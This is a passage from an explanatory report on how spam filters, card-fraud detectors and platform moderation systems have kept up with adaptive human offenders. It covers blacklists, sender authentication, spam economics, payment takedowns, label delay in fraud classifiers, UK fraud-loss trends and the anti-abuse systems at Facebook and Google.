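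The blacklist may not have deteriorated as much as the percentages suggest. From August to September, the number of spam messages it missed barely changed, from 48,000 to 46,000, while the number it stopped fell from 102,000 to 40,000. The number of messages that the researchers excluded for other reasons, such as a recipient who did not exist, rose from 21,000 to 81,000. If the mail server had started checking recipients before it consulted the blacklist, the figures would look much like this even if the blacklist was as effective as before.

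Ouyang and colleagues also tested how the network filter aged without retraining. For filters trained and tested before September 2010, the catch rate held fairly steady from month to month, but false positives reached 1.4% after one month. At that rate, a filter would block about 250 of the institute's 18,000 legitimate messages in a typical week, instead of 36. The researchers thought an operator could keep the old model for some time but would have to reset its threshold using recent mail. The 1.4% is an average, and a filter trained in July 2009 blocked only 0.10% of legitimate mail that August. Some apparent false positives may also have been mislabelled spam.

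Filters trained before September 2010 did very badly on later mail because they had learned distances that no longer held. Network signals had stayed useful for over a year, then changed within weeks when other people disrupted the botnets. Retraining the filter on four weeks of messages took under a second once a program had extracted the features. Running the network filter before a content filter cut total processing time by about a fifth for three of the four content filters. The fourth was already too fast for this to save any time.

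The network filter could not replace the blacklist. Without the blacklist, it would have caught between 16% and 42% of all spam in those four months. SNARE got its better result using mail from thousands of organizations, while a single institute sees too little of what each sender does.

### Checking the sender's identity

SPF, DKIM and DMARC are three standards for checking whether a message really came from its apparent sender, such as a bank. A blacklist cannot show this because it only identifies computers that have sent spam.

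Under SPF, a bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting IP address is on it. Under DKIM, the bank's server adds a digital signature to each message, and the receiving server checks it with a key the bank publishes. The check also shows whether anyone altered the signed parts on the way.

A criminal can pass both SPF and DKIM checks using their own domain while the message displays a bank's address. SPF checks a return address that the recipient normally never sees, and a DKIM signature can belong to any domain. DMARC requires at least one of the checks to succeed for the domain in the visible "From" line. The bank also publishes whether it wants messages that fail to be delivered, quarantined or rejected.

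Spammers adopted authentication early because anyone who controls a domain can pass the check. When Microsoft released Sender ID, a relative of SPF, in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published the correct records for them. Engineers had expected authentication to help indirectly, by preventing impersonation so that filters could learn which domains to trust.

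A spammer can get round that too by sending from somebody else's trusted domain. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) lists webmail accounts, along with botnets and hijacked address blocks, among the methods spammers turned to as blacklists improved. The fake German payment reminder of August 2026 also passed authentication.

For two decades authentication was mostly voluntary. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring it from bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google later said that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion.

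That figure shows that senders complied, but it is weak evidence about spam, because the count falls just as much when a newsletter or a spammer adds the missing records as when a spammer gives up. The limit on complaints probably puts more pressure on spammers, since a domain that draws too many complaints loses access to Gmail even if it has authenticated its mail. Stricter rules also create a new kind of false positive, such as the legitimate mail Hotmail refused in November 2026.

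### What spam cost and earned

Graham predicted in 2002 that good filters would make spam unprofitable. Testing this required knowing how many people bought anything from spam, which spammers did not publish. In 2008 researchers at the University of California's San Diego and Berkeley campuses took over part of the Storm botnet for 26 days, as Virus Bulletin's *Riders on a Storm* (2008) reports. They altered the instructions passing through their computers so that spam Storm was already sending advertised a harmless copy of its online pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no payment details.

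Storm's computers tried to send 347,590,389 of these pharmacy messages. According to Internet News' *Spam Not So Profitable?*, the messages led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one purchase attempt for every 12.4 million messages. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of the botnet's traffic, which would put revenue from the whole pharmacy campaign at around $7,000 a day. With only 28 orders in one campaign, the true purchase rate could easily have been a third lower or higher.

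The revenue came to about $7.86 per million messages. Graham had estimated that sending a million cost at least $200, and spammers for hire in 2008 still charged around $80. At $80 per million, Storm's campaign would have cost more than $25,000 and earned under $3,000. The researchers inferred that the people selling the drugs probably owned the botnet and paid little more than the wages of a few programmers. Filters had reduced responses far below Graham's best case of 15 per million messages, much as he hoped, but botnets had made sending cheap enough for spam to continue.

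In the Storm experiment, mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of the pharmacy messages. Some refusals were due to dead addresses, but blacklists also contributed. One blacklist listed 81% of the hijacked computers at some point in the experiment, and new ones typically appeared on it within an hour and a half of receiving instructions. Most domains accepted less spam from a computer after it was listed.

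Yet the large webmail providers kept nearly all of this spam out of inboxes. Hotmail refused most of it at the server, while Gmail accepted much of it and moved it to the junk folder. At Berkeley and in the Storm campaign, sender checks stopped most spam without examining its content, but content filters might have caught many of the same messages using more computing resources. Nobody has tested this by switching off one defence across a large provider, so the contribution of each is not known precisely.

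Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar of revenue, and more if costs outside the United States are included. According to the summary in Hern (2012), *The economics of spam*, these costs include time spent on unwanted mail, important messages lost in junk folders, and spending on filters and on servers with more than five times the capacity that legitimate mail would need. Rao and Reiley thought the total would have been much higher if companies had not invested in filtering.

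Raising a spammer's costs works only if the increase is large compared with the profit. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT CSAIL lecture notes, describes cars in China that intercepted signals between phones and phone towers and sent up to 200,000 spam text messages a day. The equipment cost about $1,600, which an operator could earn back in a day. The fine was under $5,000, or about three days' profit, and the police seldom caught anyone.

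### Cutting off servers and payments

The sharpest drop in spam followed the disconnection of McColo, a hosting company in San Jose that housed the servers controlling several botnets. In November 2008, after reporting by the *Washington Post*, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Spam in the traps of MessageLabs, an email security company, fell to about a third of its normal level, according to CIO's *Economies of Scale in the Spam Business*. The hijacked computers were still infected, and the botnets' operators needed only new control servers. Spam measured by Google's Postini filtering service returned to its earlier volume by late March 2009, about four months later.

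Spammers can recover even faster when they lose something cheap. Slides from ICIR, a research centre in Berkeley, describe a team that spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and trained classifiers to recognize the way each seller registered them. Twitter used the results to suspend millions of accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the team bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later the share had fallen to 50%, and prices had not changed.

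Fake websites often came down too late to stop the spam. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, Moore, Clayton and Stern compared the lifetimes of fake bank sites from September 2008 with the spam advertising them. Sites using fast flux, which hides a site behind a constantly changing set of hijacked computers, made up only 3% of the total but accounted for 68% of the spam. Criminals sent 99.997% of that spam before the sites came down. Removal did little to stop a criminal who had another domain ready, but it was worthwhile because spammers were still advertising up to 75% of the fake sites that survived for a week.

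Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the spam business that spammers could not replace so easily. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, identified the sites selling drugs, replica goods and software, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks handled the payments. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. They did not buy from every site, so the figure assumes that sites run by the same sales organization used the same bank, as nearly all their test purchases suggested.

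Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a new domain could cost under $1 and hosting as little as $30 a month, and both had many suppliers. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept these sellers as customers. The researchers proposed that Western banks refuse certain card payments to banks on a "financial blacklist". They expected investigators to update the list faster than sellers could find new banks, and called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community" (quoted in Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?*).

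Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing those banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Companies soon tested the idea, though with complaints instead of a blacklist. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product, and the card network would trace the payment to the seller's bank. Unless the bank successfully disputed the complaint, it had to stop such sales or face rising fines (Krebs on Security, 2012). Visa also tightened its rules for online pharmacies and counterfeit goods in June 2011.

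McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (*Priceless*, 2012) followed 40 sales organizations for about two years by repeatedly buying from them. Payment accounts that drew a complaint usually closed within 30 days. After 69% of these closures, the seller's next successful payment went through a different bank, compared with 46% when an account closed without a recorded complaint. The share of sellers that never completed another sale in the study was almost the same, at 21% with a complaint and 18% without. On average, complaints forced sellers to change banks but did not clearly drive more of them out of business. Changing banks could still be expensive, because banks often held back 10% of a seller's revenue for months and kept it if there was trouble. Some sellers probably lost over $1 million.

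Sellers of counterfeit software did much worse than that average. From late November 2011, a large software maker complained about every account it could find, including each replacement. One seller announced it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade and, a week later, that all its sales organizations had closed. The collapse of a Latvian bank at about the same time may have contributed to the closures. Drug sellers faced less thorough campaigns and had more money. One of their advertisers complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm", but the sellers mostly carried on.

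These cases partly support the idea that structural changes last longer than patches to a filter. Spammers got round some of Hotmail's new techniques within a week but needed months to recover from the McColo shutdown, and the software sellers had not recovered when the study ended in mid-2012. The advantage seems to depend on how long offenders take to replace what they lose. Twitter's suspensions of accounts that cost a few cents each worked for less time than many of SpamAssassin's content rules. A lasting change can also move offenders without stopping them, as when spammers left open relays for botnets, or when card fraud moved online after banks put chips in cards.

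The payment campaign also had to be repeated, with new purchases and complaints for each new account. Sellers soon began trying to block the purchases. McCoy (2016) describes payment processors that tried to recognize and refuse investigators' test purchases, using ordinary fraud-detection software and shared blacklists of suspicious buyers. The sellers now had to maintain a filter of their own, and they lost a sale whenever it rejected a real customer.

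## Payment fraud, 1992 to 2026

The card networks that helped close spammers' bank accounts had been fighting fraud against their own customers for much longer. Each fraudulent payment causes a loss that someone has to record, and British figures for these losses go back to 1991. They show how much harm got past the defences over a longer period than the spam archives cover.

### From a payment to an alert

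When a customer pays online, the bank has a few milliseconds to respond. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical system, based on one that a payment company used every day. A server first checks the card's status, balance and spending limit. Hand-written rules then block payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. The real rules are secret, but one might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. The rules have to be fast, and they have to be very precise because wrongly blocking a payment turns away a genuine customer.

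Analysis continues after a payment goes through. A program adds features that summarize the card's history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last one. More hand-written rules assign scores, so a card used on two continents within an hour might score 0.95. A classifier trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud. Investigators telephone the owners of the most suspicious cards and block any card that a criminal has used. In this design the classifier cannot stop the first fraudulent payment, but it can prevent later ones.

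Fraud is much rarer than spam. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied 54.8 million online payments made by European cardholders from August 2014 to May 2015, of which 0.24% were fraudulent, or about 440 of the 185,000 payments on an average day. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine payments would raise more than 1,800 false alarms a day, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check only 100 cards a day. The most useful measure of a classifier is therefore how many of the 100 cards it picks out have been used by a criminal.

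Investigators quickly provide labels for retraining, but only for payments on cards the system has already flagged. For other payments, the bank has to wait for customers to read their statements and dispute a payment. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, perhaps a month, the system labels it genuine. If a customer never notices a fraud, the next classifier is therefore trained on it as a genuine payment.

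Hotmail reduced a similar bias by asking volunteers to label messages that its filter would have blocked. A bank could also ask investigators to check some payments that looked innocent, but each check would take time from a riskier card. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues thought investigators would ignore such requests.

### Learning each customer's habits

In 1992 the San Diego company HNC Software began selling Falcon, a neural network that scored card payments for signs of fraud. A neural network passes measurements through layers of adjustable weights, so it can learn combinations of signs that nobody has written down as a rule. Banks needed automation because they handled too many payments for staff to review. By about 2000 Barclaycard alone was handling some 350 million a year in the United Kingdom. Outsiders could seldom judge how well such systems worked, because companies kept their data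 private and often censored their results.

Phone companies published more about their methods. American mobile phones of the 1990s broadcast their account numbers unencrypted, and a thief with fairly cheap equipment could copy the numbers into another phone and make calls at the customer's expense. Fawcett and Provost wrote in *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997) that these thieves constantly changed their methods in response to new detection techniques. The fraud might look quite different by the time someone had tuned a detector by hand. Fawcett later made a similar case about spam.

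The two researchers, at the phone company NYNEX, first tried to classify individual calls and failed. A call from Brooklyn is normal for someone who lives there but may be strange for a customer in Boston. Honest customers also sometimes make odd calls, so any classifier that caught many of the defrauded accounts raised too many false alarms.

Their system, DC-1, therefore looked for changes in each customer's behaviour over a whole day. It built a detector in three steps:

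1. A rule-learning program compared the fraudulent and legitimate calls within each account. One rule it might find is that a night-time call from the Bronx has an 89% chance of being fraudulent on that account. The program then chose the most useful rules from all the accounts.
2. The system turned each chosen rule into a monitor, which learned how much of that kind of calling was normal for each customer and measured how far a new day departed from it.
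3. A neural network learned how much weight to give each monitor, and raised an alarm when the combined evidence was strong enough.

In Fawcett and Provost's experiments, this automatic method detected fraud better than hand-crafted methods. It also automated more of the retraining than most spam filters did, because the phone company could rebuild the whole detector, including the list of patterns to look for, from recent calls.

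The industry also expected a more lasting fix from phones that could prove their identity with a secret key. Such phones would be very hard to copy, and some predicted that they would eventually end cloning. But about 30 million phones in use in the United States lacked this feature, so companies still needed detectors until customers replaced those phones.

### A thirty-day wait for labels

An example with mostly invented numbers illustrates the effect of label delay. Suppose a gang finds a new way to use stolen card details and commits 20 frauds a day, starting on day 1. The classifier misses all of them. Customers dispute each payment 30 days later, and the classifier needs 200 labelled examples to learn the pattern.

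The first 20 labels arrive on day 31, and the 200th on day 40. The bank retrains overnight and starts using the new classifier on day 41. By then 800 frauds have gone through. At £132 each, the average for British remote purchases in 2025, they cost £105,600. If labels took only a week, the bank would have its 200 examples on day 17, after 340 frauds costing about £45,000.

Retraining more often would not help, because the bank already retrains every night. A gang that changed its method every 30 days would always be ahead of a classifier that learned only from disputes. The bank could react sooner if investigators happened to find a few frauds in the first week and wrote a rule against them. It could also use methods that need no labels and look for payments unlike the customer's usual ones or those of similar customers, although unusual spending is often honest.

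### Keeping fast and slow labels apart

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues wanted to make better use of investigators' verdicts, the few labels that arrive quickly. Adding these to the rest of the training data does little, because older payments vastly outnumber them. The researchers instead trained one classifier only on the verdicts and another only on the labels that arrived later, then averaged the two probabilities.

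They tested this on the 2014–15 payments and on 21.8 million payments from September 2013 to January 2014. In the main experiment, they assumed a seven-day label delay and retrained each classifier daily. The table shows how many of the 100 cards checked each day had been used for fraud.

| Labels used in training | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 21 | 25 |
| Fast and late labels mixed | 22 | 25 |
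| Fast labels only | 32 | 32 |
| Separate classifiers, averaged | 35 | 37 |
| Every recent payment labelled at once | 25 | 30 |

Keeping the labels apart found about 50% more defrauded cards than mixing them. It also did better than the classifier in the last row, which had correct labels for every recent payment, something no bank could obtain. That classifier learned mostly from ordinary purchases, which helped it rank payments in general. Its ranking error (1-AUC) was 4%, against 6% for the averaged classifiers and more than 10% for the one trained only on fast labels. But investigators see only the top of the ranking, and a classifier trained on suspicious cases was better at choosing among those.

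With a label delay of 15 days and more training data, a classifier that was never updated found 23 defrauded cards per 100 in 2014–15, while one retrained daily on late labels found 24. In the shorter 2013–14 period, the figures were 20 and 24. An average of separate classifiers found 38 in both periods. The unchanged classifier got worse relative to the retrained one, but daily retraining on late labels helped much less than adding the fast labels. The number of frauds varied a lot from day to day, so these averages over several months may hide periods when the old classifier did badly.

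To test a sudden change, the researchers joined payments from months far apart. The classifier trained on late labels found 12.5% fewer defrauded cards after the join, and the averaged pair found 7.7% fewer. But as in the tests on stored spam, the criminals could not react to the new classifiers.

### Does a better test score mean less fraud?

The statistician David Hand raised a more general objection to evidence of this kind in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), arguing that researchers had overstated the practical value of new classification methods. Simple methods usually achieve most of the possible improvement, and the further gain from a more sophisticated method may be smaller than the errors in the test itself.

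Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, one of the oldest classification methods, with the best published result on each of ten randomly chosen data sets. In every case, the old method achieved at least 85% of the best method's reduction in error over always guessing the most common class. On one set of image data, guessing this way was wrong 76% of the time, the old method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The old method therefore achieved about 91% of the best method's reduction, but still made about six times as many errors.

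Whether that last difference matters depends on how the classifier will be used. Hand pointed out that the data a classifier is used on often differ from its training data, because conditions change over time. The labels may be wrong or the definition of a class uncertain. Researchers often count all errors as equally bad, which is seldom right, and may get better results from their favourite method simply because they know how to use it. Any of these problems could cancel a small advantage. Fraud detection has all of them, including labels that are wrong when a customer doesn't notice a theft.

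Several statisticians and computer scientists replied to Hand. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted that developers often oversell new methods but said the methods could still have brought important progress. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience to give many more real examples of complex models failing. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, offered further evidence for simple rules but described a way to compare classifiers when nobody knows the costs of errors or how common each class will be. A method that performs best under all plausible conditions has a real advantage.

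In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances but asked how much of them held up in practice. He accepted Friedman's example of programs that read postcodes, but thought the data in that problem hardly change. Fraud data change a great deal. The results of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues partly support Hand, since every row in their table used the same learning method and the gain came from handling the labels realistically. The ranking of the classifiers also changed with the performance measure. But the gain was measured in a test, so it may shrink in use.

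### Losses per £100 of spending

Bank losses provide a check that does not depend on a researcher's test set. No single publication covers the whole British series. The figures for 1991 to 1996 come from a Home Office study, Levi and Handley's *Prevention of Plastic Card Fraud* (1998). Those for 2004 and 2006 are from Professional Security, and the one for 2008 is from MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*. The figure for early 2011 is from *Is UK Card Fraud Up...or Down?*, a blog post by FICO, which now sells Falcon. Those for 2012 and 2013 are from Treasury News Network's *Fraud losses on UK cards rose 16% in 2013*, and the one for 2015 is from Professional Security's *UK payment card fraud losses rise*. The rest are from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banking trade body.

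| Years | Pence lost to card fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|
| 1991 to 1996 | 38, 32, 22, 14, 10, 9 |
| 2004, 2006, 2008 | 14.1, 9.5, 12 |
| First half of 2011, 2012, 2013, 2015 | 6.6, 7.1, 7.4, 8.3 |
| 2016 to 2020 | 8.4, 8.3, 7.0, 8.4, 7.6 |
| 2021 to 2025 | 6.3, 6.0, 5.8, 6.0, 5.7 |

The figures are not perfectly comparable, because those for the 1990s leave out cash withdrawals, which had a much lower rate of fraud. The 7.0 for 2018 looks wrong, because card losses rose by 19% that year. For both figures to be right, card spending would have had to jump by about 40% and then fall back. UK Finance may have listed some rates against the wrong year.

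The rate has risen and fallen several times while trending down, and it has never come close to zero. It was lower in 2025 than in any other year listed, but less than a penny below its 2011 level, having risen in between.

Levi and Handley attributed the steep fall of the early 1990s to better modelling of customers' spending and to several changes that involved no learning. Banks raised the share of payments that needed their approval from 10% to 45%. They also identified addresses where thieves often stole new cards from the post, and delivered cards there securely or had customers collect them. Losses from cards stolen in the post fell from £32.9 million in 1991 to £10 million in 1996. But Levi and Handley warned that fraud levels "soon rise dramatically if measures are relaxed", and they expected counterfeiting and telephone-order fraud to grow fastest.

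Losses soon rose again, from about £83 million in 1995 to nearly £300 million in 2000 (Levi and Handley, 2002), and had passed £500 million by 2004.

### Chip cards and displacement

The chip on a payment card is much harder to copy than the magnetic stripe. In 2005 British banks introduced chip and PIN, which required shoppers to enter a four-digit number instead of signing. According to the trade body APACS (2006), losses from counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell by £58.4 million that year, or 24%. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS* (2006) reports that losses from cards stolen in the post fell by 45% to £40 million. Fraud by internet, phone and post, where nobody checks the chip, rose by £32.4 million, or 21%.

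Even if chip cards caused that entire rise, it cancelled only about a third of the savings, and they probably did not cause all of it. Hansard (2004), the record of the British parliament, shows that remote fraud had already risen from £29.3 million in 1999 to £116.4 million in 2003, as more people shopped online. Remote purchases made up about 30% of card-fraud losses in 2004, 54% in 2008 and 71% in 2025. Displacement and the growth of online shopping both contributed, but the totals don't show how much each added.

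Criminals also took copied cards abroad. By 2008 fraud on British cards in other countries had nearly doubled in two years, mostly in places that still accepted magnetic stripes. AusPayNet's *Australian payments fraud details and data 2016* (2016) later described the same problem with Australian cards, as criminals rushed to use fake ones in American shops before they switched to chips. Counterfeit fraud on Australian cards rose by 77% overseas and fell by 10% at home.

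As more countries adopted chips, criminals had fewer places to use counterfeit cards. These cards cost British banks £129.7 million in 2004, according to The Register (2005), but £4.7 million in 2025. Counterfeiting has nearly disappeared and has stayed rare for years. No retrained spam filter in the earlier studies had that effect on such a widely used trick.

Chips did less to reduce overall fraud in the United States. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that after the switch to chip cards in 2015, debit-card fraud rates on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose until 2021, both in shops and remotely.

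Higher spending also explains much of the fall in Britain's loss rate. From 2016 to 2025 the rate fell by 32%, but the amount stolen fell by only 4%, from £618 million to £595 million. The number of defrauded cards rose from 1.8 million to 3.8 million a year. Passcodes sent to customers' phones made large thefts harder, so criminals took smaller sums from more people, often after tricking them into revealing the codes. Banks estimate that the value of card fraud they prevented rose from £986 million to £1.33 billion, which increased the share of attempted fraud they stopped from 61% to 69% by value. Losses barely fell because criminals attempted more fraud.

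Other countries' rates are now similar. Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) reports worldwide losses of $33.41 billion in 2024, or 6.4 cents per $100. The rate was 6.6 cents in 2023, and Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* forecasts a further fall for 2025. In Australia, the rate fell from 7.8 to 7.2 cents per $100 in the year to June 2025, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*.

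### When the victim makes the payment

Card fraud figures leave out authorized push payment scams, a fast-growing kind of fraud in which the criminal persuades victims to send the money themselves. The payment comes from the customer's own device with the correct password, so many of the signs that reveal a stolen card are missing. UK Finance's totals for card fraud and for these scams are moving in opposite directions.

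| | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments the customer did not authorize | £784m | £709m | £703m |
| Payments the victim authorized | £421m | £460m | £576m |
| Total | £1,205m | £1,168m | £1,280m |

The trend continued in the first half of 2026. UK losses to authorized scams rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorized losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that fraudulent payments of all kinds in Ireland rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million.

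Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) attributes the shift to criminals targeting people and outside suppliers because payment systems are well defended. Visa sells fraud protection and has an interest in saying its controls work, but the British figures fit this explanation. They would also fit if scams had simply become easier to run, since criminals can now reach victims cheaply through social platforms and write convincing messages with AI.

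There is clearer evidence of a shift from one kind of scam to another. In 2020 more than half of losses came from scams in which victims meant to pay someone genuine, such as a solicitor, but a criminal gave them different account details. Banks began checking whether the name a customer typed matched the account, and showing warnings before payment. By 2025 these scams caused less than a quarter of losses. Losses from fake sellers, investments and romances, and from advance-fee scams, rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million. In those scams the account name may match, because the victim intends to pay that person.

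These scams also lengthen label delay. An investment scam may begin with small payments that look normal, and the victim may take years to realize that the investment does not exist. Some labels therefore take much longer than a month to reach the detector. For the same reason, some of the losses recorded in 2025 came from scams that began earlier, so the rise that year partly reflects older crimes.

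In October 2024 Britain made reimbursement mandatory for many victims of authorized scams. The rules cover individuals, charities and very small businesses that pay by domestic bank transfer, normally up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals have opened to collect the money. In the first year, banks returned 88% of the losses covered by the rules. Across all authorized scams, including those outside the rules, they returned 61% in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, and 65% in the first half of 2026.

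Reimbursement moves the loss from victims to banks and does not by itself reduce what criminals receive. UK Finance, which wants technology and phone companies to share the cost, says reimbursement is not stopping the fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent evaluation for the Payment Systems Regulator that found lower losses and a net benefit in the first year. But UK Finance's total for authorized scams rose by £92 million in 2025. That total includes international payments and larger companies, which the reimbursement rules do not cover. Both findings could be right if scammers moved to those payments, but the published totals do not show whether they did.

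## Content moderation on large platforms, 2009 to 2026

Many scammers find their victims on social platforms, whose operators run their own filters for scams and spam, as well as for nudity, threats, bullying and hate speech. Using a stolen card is still fraud, as it was in 1992, but Facebook sometimes rewrites its rules on what counts as hate speech, so a classifier can go out of date even if users behave exactly as before.

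### From a report to a label

Platforms find some bad posts through user reports and others by comparing new posts with items that moderators have already removed. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. It calculates a code from a picture's visual pattern. Similar pictures get similar codes, so a resized copy still matches, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely when someone alters one pixel. Matching cannot find new material, so platforms also use classifiers.

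*Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) explains that Facebook removes a post automatically only when its classifier rates a violation as highly likely. At lower scores, the platform may show the post to fewer people, stop recommending the group it came from, or send it to a human reviewer. Users can appeal the removal of their posts. The reviewers' decisions, including those on appeal, can then serve as labels for training the next classifier.

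These labels have gaps much like those in a bank's records, because people can report only what they see and many never appeal. Labels also become outdated when a platform changes a rule. A classifier trained on the old decisions would learn the old rule, so someone has to relabel or discard them.

In 2016 Facebook still relied on user reports for the vast majority of its removals. By early 2018 its software was finding nearly all the spam it removed and 96% of the nudity, but only 38% of the hate speech. Rosen (2018), in *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*, explained that the software could not reliably tell an attack from a victim's description of one. It also lacked training examples in less widely used languages.

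### Facebook's attack cycle

By March 2011 Facebook was checking 25 billion user actions a day, with a peak of 650,000 a second. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla) describes the software behind these checks and divides the contest with attackers into four phases. In Attack, nobody has noticed the abuse. In Detect, Facebook has noticed it but is still training a model or preparing some other response. In Defense, the response is working and the attacker has not yet noticed. In Mutate, the attacker looks for a way around it. Facebook aimed to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the others, which would raise attackers' costs until the abuse was unprofitable.

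One way to lengthen Defense was to hide the response from the attacker. A suspected phisher could still see the messages he had sent, but their recipients could not. This made it harder to test the filter, as spammers had done at Hotmail by sending messages to their own accounts.

To make attackers take longer to adapt, Facebook filtered on features that were hard for them to change. One group of phishers had used hijacked accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines. When Facebook began filtering these, the phishers disguised them with punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then used user reports, signs of disguise and the senders' IP addresses, which forced the phishers to use botnets and proxy networks. Stein and his co-authors report that Facebook stopped this attack, but that similar ones "happen all the time".

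Platforms often valued a quick response over an accurate one. One phishing campaign began with a few hijacked accounts and grew as victims gave away their passwords, which let the attacker send messages from their accounts too. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour. Stein and colleagues describe an attack that has reached 1,000 users and will reach 100,000 by the next day. They would rather respond at once with a classifier with 2% false positives than wait a day for one with 1%. If those rates apply to the affected users, that means 20 mistakes instead of 1,000. A mistake could also be easier to fix than a lost email, since one possible response was to ask the user to prove their identity.

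Much of the engineering was therefore about speed. Analysts could write a new feature and load it without restarting the system. Simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour, updated within 15 milliseconds. More complex features, such as how many different people had posted the link, could take a day but were harder for attackers to adapt to.

Facebook could also test the classifier by not acting on its decisions for a small group of users. For instance, it could deliver friend requests that the software had classified as unwanted and count how many people rejected them. This provided labels for cases that the filter would normally hide, but it exposed some users to abuse.

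Stein and colleagues believed the system had helped make Facebook the safest place on the internet, but they published no figures for how much abuse still got through. They expected the cycle to continue. Facebook's *My first year fighting spam* describes a team that was new in 2011, which fought the most pressing attacks and built more defences during quieter periods.

The later history of fake accounts suggests that the cycle continued. In 2011, fake accounts on Facebook tended to be younger than genuine ones because Facebook kept finding and disabling them. The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes an operation in Pakistan that mass-produced about 575,000 accounts and left most of them dormant. Meta believes someone was probably storing them until they were old enough to look genuine.

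Facebook disabled about 583 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2018 and estimated that 3% to 4% of active accounts were still fake. Meta (2026) reported acting against 1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, when fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users. The two percentages have different bases, but there is no sign in them that the problem was going away.

### Google's advertising filter

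*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google looked for advertisements that sold counterfeit goods, stole passwords or spread malicious software. Google considered missing a bad advertisement and blocking a legitimate one to be extremely serious errors. Software decided the clear cases, and trained experts judged many of the difficult ones.

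Because almost all advertisers are honest, a program that simply minimizes its total errors may learn too little from the few bad examples. Google's program instead learned from pairs, each with one bad advertisement and one good one. If x₁ and x₂ are the measured features of the bad and good advertisements, and w is the list of weights, the penalty for a pair is

max(0, 1 − w·(x₁ − x₂)).

The penalty is zero when the bad advertisement scores at least 1 point higher than the good one. Reducing the total penalty tends to reduce 1-AUC, the chance of ranking a random pair of one bad and one good advertisement in the wrong order. At the high precision Google required for automatic blocking, this method increased the share of bad advertisements caught by up to 15%.

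Detecting some kinds of abuse required two stages. A coarse model first set aside the clearly good advertisements, then a specialized model for each kind of abuse checked the rest.

Google tried using cheap crowd workers for labelling, but their work was not good enough, so it had to ration its experts' time. Google needed the experts to settle hard cases, supply training examples, spot new tricks and measure the system's errors, and the best advertisements to review for one purpose were often poor choices for another. It grouped advertisements by language, whether they were new or recently blocked, and how likely they were to be bad, then chose some from each group for them to review.

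Within a group, each advertisement got a priority equal to its number of views divided by a random number between 0 and 1. An advertisement with a thousand views had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a priority of a million, a level that one with a million views always reached. The experts therefore saw most of the widely viewed advertisements and a few of the others, and Google could correct for the uneven sampling when it estimated error rates. Compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose, this method increased the experts' effective impact by 50% and cut the time needed to calculate unbiased error figures by about a factor of ten.

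The experts also wrote rules by hand. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact, but Google could use them within minutes of discovering a new attack. Google removed rules that stopped working, as SpamAssassin's volunteers did. When the experts found a new kind of abuse, a few dozen labelled examples were often enough to develop a model for it.

Google rescaled its published precision and recall figures to protect sensitive data, so outsiders can compare its methods with each other but cannot tell how many bad advertisements got through. The results also do not show whether the work became easier over time.

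### Edited videos and coded words

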